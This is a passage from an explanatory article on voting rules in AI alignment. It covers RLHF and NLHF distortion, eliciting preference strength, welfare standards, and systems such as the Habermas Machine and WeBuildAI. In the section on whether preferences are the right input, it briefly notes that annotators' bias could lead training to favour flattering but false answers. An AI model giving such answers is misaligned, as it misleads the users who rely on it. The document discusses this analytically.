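If each option's score can be set freely and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, Bradley–Terry training always produces the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the limit for maximal lotteries, so this upper bound is of order η². When η is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about η, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. The exact worst case between these bounds is unknown.

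The loss can be greater when developers restrict how far the policy may move. Suppose η = 4.6, 96 percent of voters value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the other 4 percent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. In a direct comparison, 69 percent choose A over B. But B beats C 4.9 percent of the time and A beats C 4.4 percent of the time, because the voters who value B almost always choose it over C. If nearly all the data on A and B come from comparisons with C, training gives B a higher score than A.

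That wouldn't matter if the policy could switch to C, the best response. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, the restriction keeps C rare, and training moves the policy from A to B. A's average welfare is 0.19 and B's is 0.04, a ratio of nearly 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that such ratios can grow exponentially with η. Under the same restriction, the version of NLHF they study still has the guarantee of maximal lotteries, but relative to the best policy the restriction allows.

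The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model normally gives. Developers often sample responses for comparison from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match. The exponential result is therefore a reason to check for a mismatch, but it doesn't show how badly training usually performs. A 2026 follow-up by Oko, Haghtalab and colleagues has the more favourable subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

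The model also assumes that everyone has the same η and that inconsistent choices reflect weak preferences. An annotator who always picks the shorter answer but hardly cares about length would seem to have a strong preference, while one who cares a great deal but makes many mistakes would seem nearly indifferent. The guarantee of 2.34 applies to real annotators only to the extent that their consistency reflects how much they care.

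### Asking voters for more

Developers can also collect more information about how strong people's preferences are. One answer per person can't show whether an even split between A and B comes from indifference or from two groups with strong opposing views. If each person judged the pair twice, without remembering their first answer, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views almost never would.

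Halpern and colleagues review several ways of asking for more:

- **Two comparisons per voter.** Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show that, under certain assumptions about voters' values, two answers from each person are enough to work out what types of voter there are and how common each type is. Developers could then optimise any welfare standard directly.
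- **Best-of-three questions.** Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) find that asking for the best of three options, instead of two, makes it possible to recover nearly the whole pattern of preferences, again under assumptions about its structure.
- **Response times.** Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2026) use the time a person takes to answer as a further sign of how strong the preference is. This costs annotators no extra effort, though long texts and distractions also slow people down.

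Extra comparisons from each voter help only if the rule takes into account which answers came from the same person. Borda and maximal lotteries don't, so the lower limit of about η/2 still applies to them when each voter makes two or more comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a slightly altered version of their example, in which the best option narrowly loses to every other, so a rule designed to avoid such options almost never selects it.

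Asking voters about three options at a time also lowers distortion in the metric model. Cai and colleagues study a game in which one player draws two options from a lottery, the other picks a single option, and a random voter chooses the best of the three. Drawing one winner from the first player's equilibrium lottery gives a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33, compared with 3 for pairwise shares. The calculation needs only the share of voters who would choose each option from every group of three. No rule based on rankings of three options at a time can achieve a lower distortion.

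Shah reports that distortion falls sharply if voters rank the options and also state exact values for a few of them. With 100 options and many voters, the limit on distortion is of the order of 100 with one stated value per voter, 10 with two and 5 with three. These limits depend on honest and comparable answers, but people may use numbers differently, and a voter who exaggerates gains influence.

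### Is average welfare the right standard?

Average welfare can hide large differences between people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a value of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first because it leaves nobody badly served.

Two common alternatives favour the first response. The maximin standard compares only the worst-off voters, who get 2 from the first response and 1 from the second. Nash welfare multiplies the voters' values together, which for one voter from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

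Suppose 90 voters value X at 1 and ten value it at 0.1, while all 100 value Y at 0.6. Average welfare is higher for X (0.91 against 0.60), but maximin chooses Y. Maximin lets a small minority decide the result even when everyone else loses a lot. Nash welfare is a compromise. It chooses X here, but would choose Y if the ten valued X at 0.001, because one very low value can outweigh many high ones. Another advantage of Nash welfare is that multiplying all of one voter's values by the same number doesn't change which option wins, though it still needs a meaningful zero for each voter.

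Pairwise shares alone can't support either standard, because an indifferent population and a divided one can produce the same shares. Developers who want to protect badly served voters therefore need more than one answer per person or another measure of how strongly people feel. In the metric model, though, keeping voters' average distance from the winner low gives everyone some protection. Cai and colleagues cite a result that a distortion of 3 for average distance implies a distortion of at most 5 for a wide range of other standards, including the worst-off voter's distance.

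Another objection is that a shared system should reflect the population instead of maximising any total. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a penalty, both standard training and NLHF always choose X if 50.1 percent of people prefer it to Y. They want each response's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. In the opening example, a fully proportional policy would give A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, for an average welfare of about 0.50, which is better than always giving A but worse than always giving B.

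Pairwise data limit these first-choice shares but don't always determine them. Everyone who ranks X first also prefers X to each rival, so the share who rank X first can't exceed X's smallest pairwise share. In the three-response table, the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 100, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. In the four-response table, the limits are 39 percent for A, 35 for B, 37 for C and 40 for D, so many different sets of shares are possible. Kim and colleagues' method works out which distributions fit the comparisons and chooses a policy close to them. It also limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting.

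Proportional choice works well when every popular answer is acceptable, as with the style of a poem. Like a maximal lottery, it works much less well for safety rules, which require one consistent behaviour.

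## Where have voting rules chosen what an AI system says or does?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all train models on human comparisons, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Something close to Borda's rule has therefore probably influenced what widely used assistants say, without anyone having to choose it. Researchers in a few projects have chosen a voting rule deliberately. Three of these projects learn people's preferences in advance and use them to simulate an election for each new decision.

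| System | Options | Voters | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Statements of a group's shared view | Predicted rankings for each group member | Schulze |
| WeBuildAI | Organisations that could receive a food donation | Models built by donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | Borda |
| Moral Machine system | What a self-driving car does in an unavoidable crash | Preferences learned from 1.3 million people | Any of several rules that agree in this setting |

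### A statement for a divided group

The Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, consists of two language models that help people with different opinions find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with thousands of people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other directly:

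1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. One model writes many candidate statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. The other model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. Members rank several of the system's statements themselves, and the same rule names the winner.
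6. Members criticise the winner in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select new statements.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies the rule as Schulze's. The researchers wanted a rule that resists clones because a language model writes many similar statements, which could otherwise split the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain why they use rankings in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* An earlier version added up each person's predicted satisfaction, which assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people and may reward those who exaggerate.

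In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member as a mediator and offered a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time.

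The process also increased agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position. This gap widened by about 8 percentage points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

These results don't show that Schulze's rule was the best choice. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval, but this doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the predictions. Schulze's rule can also easily leave several of 32 candidates tied, because with five complete rankings, the margin between two candidates can only be 20, 60 or 100 points.

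*Habermolt* (2026) describes a related system in which an AI agent represents each user. An agent can add a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the statements, and the system uses Schulze's rule to choose the winner. Resistance to clones matters even more in this design, because the agents that vote can also add options.

### Who should receive a food donation?

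For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organisations that need it. Choosing a recipient means balancing fairness against the length of volunteers' journeys. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff each built models of their own priorities. For every donation, these models rank the possible recipients, and Borda's rule combines the rankings into a recommendation, which the system explains to staff.

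When the researchers tested the system on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. But a test on past data can't show how recipients or volunteers would respond to the new allocations.

A good argument for using Borda's rule with predicted rankings is that its result is likely to stay the same when the predictions contain errors. Anson Kahng and colleagues, including several members of the WeBuildAI team, proved this in 2019. They also proved that rules with pairwise majority consistency lack this robustness. Borda's rule adds up many predictions, so errors partly cancel out, whereas a few errors can reverse a close majority.

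This counts against Schulze's rule in the Habermas Machine, where voters' preferences are also predicted. But resistance to clones (near-identical options) matters more there than in choosing among food banks, because a list of statements can include many paraphrases of the same one. Several similar food banks could still affect a Borda result.

### Choices in an unavoidable crash

The Moral Machine website shows visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asks which one a self-driving car should choose. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to build and evaluate a system for such decisions. People can't vote during an emergency, so the system learns their preferences in advance and combines them when a dilemma arises.

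Their choice of rule relies on a condition called swap-dominance. X swap-dominates Y if every ranking that puts X above Y is at least as common as the same ranking with X and Y exchanged. X then has at least half the votes against Y and does at least as well as Y against every other option, so Borda and majority comparisons both favour X. If one option swap-dominates all the others, many rules can choose it, and the choice between those rules matters little.

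*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other kinds of dominance. It finds that many well-known rules choose the most dominant option, depending on how the system learns voters' preferences.

That last condition matters because real groups may not have a dominant option. In the loan example, 60 voters rank the options A-B-C and none rank them B-A-C, but 40 rank them B-C-A and none rank them A-C-B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and Borda and majority rule choose different options. A statistical model could make the two rules give the same result by smoothing over the disagreement between the two blocs.

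### Separate decisions or a general policy?

All these systems hold a separate vote for each output, and the results can conflict with something every voter believes. Suppose three voters decide whether an assistant should give firm advice on three topics.

| | Money | Health | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

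Every voter thinks the assistant should hold back on one topic, but it gives firm advice on all three.

People can vote on whole policies or on written principles. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, researchers trained an AI system to design a way of redistributing money in an investment game. They aimed for one that players would prefer to the alternatives, and report that players did prefer it. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, and Anthropic trained a model on the results.

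Voting on principles doesn't settle how to apply them. Lee and colleagues observe that people who fully agree on a moral principle often disagree about how an algorithm should implement it. For example, a vote for "respect the user's choices" doesn't determine whether an AI assistant should advise a user to lend money to a brother.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the related concern that people who give feedback to train an AI system can't know what policy it will learn or how their answers will affect new cases. For example, they might intend the system to treat male and female job applicants equally, but end up with one whose decisions they consider biased. It would therefore help to show voters how a proposed principle changes a sample of actual responses before they vote on it.

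### Choosing between AI systems

Voting rules can also help developers decide which AI system to use. Lanctot and colleagues treat each test as a voter. In their example, the tests are five events in which three agents compete. The agents finish in the order C-A-B in two events, and in the orders A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A in the other three.

C beats each of the others in three of the five events, so every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses C. But A and C tie under plurality, with two wins each, and under Borda, with 6 points each. The Elo system, a chess rating method that many AI leaderboards have adopted, also gives A and C equal ratings.

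Clones can distort Elo's predictions, too. In another example, A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues extend maximal lotteries to produce a full ranking. They calculate the lottery, put every agent with a positive probability in the top tier, remove those agents and repeat to form the next tier. On the four-response table, this would put A, B and C in the first tier and D in the second.

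Treating tests as voters spares developers from converting speed, accuracy and other scores to a common scale, but it ignores how much better one agent did on each test. An agent that was slightly better than its rival on three of five tests and dangerously worse on the other two would still win, so developers may need to set minimum standards that wins on other tests can't offset.

### The case for choosing a rule openly

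Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what to ask and how to combine the answers, instead of leaving the method of combining them implicit in training. They illustrate how much that method can matter using an example with 23 voters and three new options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
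| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

C wins under Borda, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant-runoff voting, because C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B 12–11. B wins under ranked pairs, which disregards A's one-vote win over B because it is the smallest in a cycle.

They expect a more deliberate approach to bring a fairer system, wider public acceptance and more accurate answers to factual questions. Condorcet's jury theorem provides a mathematical basis for the last benefit. If 101 people independently judge a claim and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. That falls to about 2 percent if each person has a 40 percent chance. Adding voters therefore improves accuracy only when people's errors are fairly independent and they are more often right than wrong.

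Conitzer and colleagues suggest several places to add an explicit rule:

- **Before fitting the reward model.** Several people rank the responses to each prompt, a voting rule produces one collective ranking, and the reward model learns from that ranking.
- **Before training the policy.** A model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate a response. Developers combine the ratings for a representative sample of people into one reward.
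- **When creating examples.** Simulated voters choose a winning response to each prompt, and the language model learns to imitate the winners.
- **When answering a user.** The system writes many responses, simulates a vote on them and returns the winner.

The first method fits existing training most easily. If the reward model can give each response to the prompt its own score, it can reproduce the collective ranking under any voting rule. The last method is the most flexible, because developers could change the rule without retraining the language model, but it takes much more computation. With 32 candidate responses and 1,000 simulated voters, the system would need 32,000 predicted ratings to produce each answer.

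### Who votes, and who writes the options?

A voting rule can't determine who should have a vote. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect, a much larger group than the annotators companies recruit. Since developers can't ask everybody, they could choose a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Developers might also want to give experts more weight on some questions instead of treating all voters alike.

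The Habermas Machine shows how difficult it can be to treat people equally. People over 65 were underrepresented in its training data, although the system did equally well with a representative sample of the UK population. A simulated election also depends on predicting people's preferences accurately. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who don't naturally write in standard English. Everyone's predicted ranking would then count equally, but some people's would be wrong more often. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

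The person or model that writes the options also has power over the result. If every candidate response advises lending the money, no voting rule can choose one that advises against it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm, using a system for assigning students as its example.

The Habermas Machine excluded exact duplicates from its candidate statements but had no special method for making them represent the range of opinions. *Habermolt* partly addresses this by letting every user's agent add statements. Including "none of these" as an option would also partly address it. If a majority preferred that option to every candidate, it would be a clear sign that new statements should be written.

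### Are preferences the right input?

People sometimes prefer answers that aren't good for them. Dai and Fleisig point to research suggesting that annotators favour long answers and answers that agree with the user. Changing the voting rule can't remove a bias that most voters share. If there are only two options, and 70 percent of voters prefer a flattering but false answer to an accurate one, every Condorcet-consistent rule will choose the false answer.

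Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people have "true" values behind their biased answers, and warn that someone could use corrections for bias to remove inconvenient feedback. For factual questions, developers can avoid much of this problem by checking whether each answer is true and putting only the acceptable ones to a vote, but there may be no such check for questions about values.

Another reply is to let people reconsider before they vote. *Deep mechanism design* argues that training AI on votes provides only a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The Habermas Machine adds some deliberation. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

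The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. However, the system doesn't check facts and the assembly had no expert witnesses, so participants could converge on a mistaken view. Agreement after deliberation is still better evidence of what people would accept than a quick comparison is.

### Can a majority impose harm on a minority?

When voters choose between two options, any rule that follows the majority lets 60 voters outvote 40, no matter how much the 40 stand to lose. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* acknowledges that its approach may favour the majority at the minority's expense. *Deep mechanism design* raises the same concern about a study that recruited participants online and used simple majority rule.

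The criticism stage of the Habermas Machine offers minorities some protection. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and in a numerical analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. But influence on wording does not necessarily protect a minority from harm. Opinions also moved towards the majority's side more often than towards the minority's.

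Splitting a large vote into stages could also let a minority win. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that 1,000 people could work in 100 groups of ten, then combine the groups' statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. If each stage were a simple majority vote between the same two statements, 216 people could defeat the other 784. They would need six votes in each of six groups, in each of six clusters of ten groups. Assigning people to groups at random makes such an extreme result very unlikely, but the less popular statement could still win a close contest.

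A more direct safeguard is for developers to exclude some options before the vote, such as any response that reveals private information or helps someone attack a minority. Someone still has to set those limits, and opponents could reasonably call them undemocratic. But most democracies limit what a majority may do, and the same reasoning applies when a vote sets the behaviour of a system that minorities also have to use.

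### One winner, or several?

Some disagreements don't need a single winner. Kim and colleagues favour proportional choice and express that aim as two conditions. Let w be the share of voters who rank an option first.

- **Proportionality:** the option's probability is at least α × w. If α is 0.5, the favourite of 40 percent of voters gets a probability of at least 20 percent.
- **Limited manipulation:** if those voters misreport their other preferences, they can't raise the probability above γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. If both numbers are 0.5, the limit for a group of 40 percent is 70 percent. If γ₁ is 1, the limit is exactly 40 percent.

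Borda's rule and maximal lotteries violate both conditions for every permitted choice of these numbers. Random dictatorship meets both in their strongest form, while Kim and colleagues' method meets weaker versions but needs only pairwise data. Their method has a setting that trades proportionality for a higher chance of choosing the Condorcet winner.

Their first condition protects only first choices. In the earlier example, where P, Q and R split the first places equally and everyone ranks X second, a strictly proportional rule never chooses X, even if everyone likes X almost as much as their favourite. Proportional choice is therefore most attractive when people would be unhappy with a compromise.

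Developers could also build different systems for different groups. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to two restaurants instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they dislike. Developers could define the groups in advance, for example by country, or find them in the feedback. This could work well for tone or style, where one person's choice has little effect on others. But separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, some institutions need one system for everyone, and AI systems with different goals might come into conflict.

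Conitzer and colleagues also suggest choosing several winners and combining them into one reply that lists typical answers. This gives users a range of views without a random draw, but it isn't neutral. In the loan example, such a list would look much like response B, which sets out considerations on each side, and 60 of the 100 voters would rather have a clear recommendation. A combined reply is a new option, so developers should include it in the vote.
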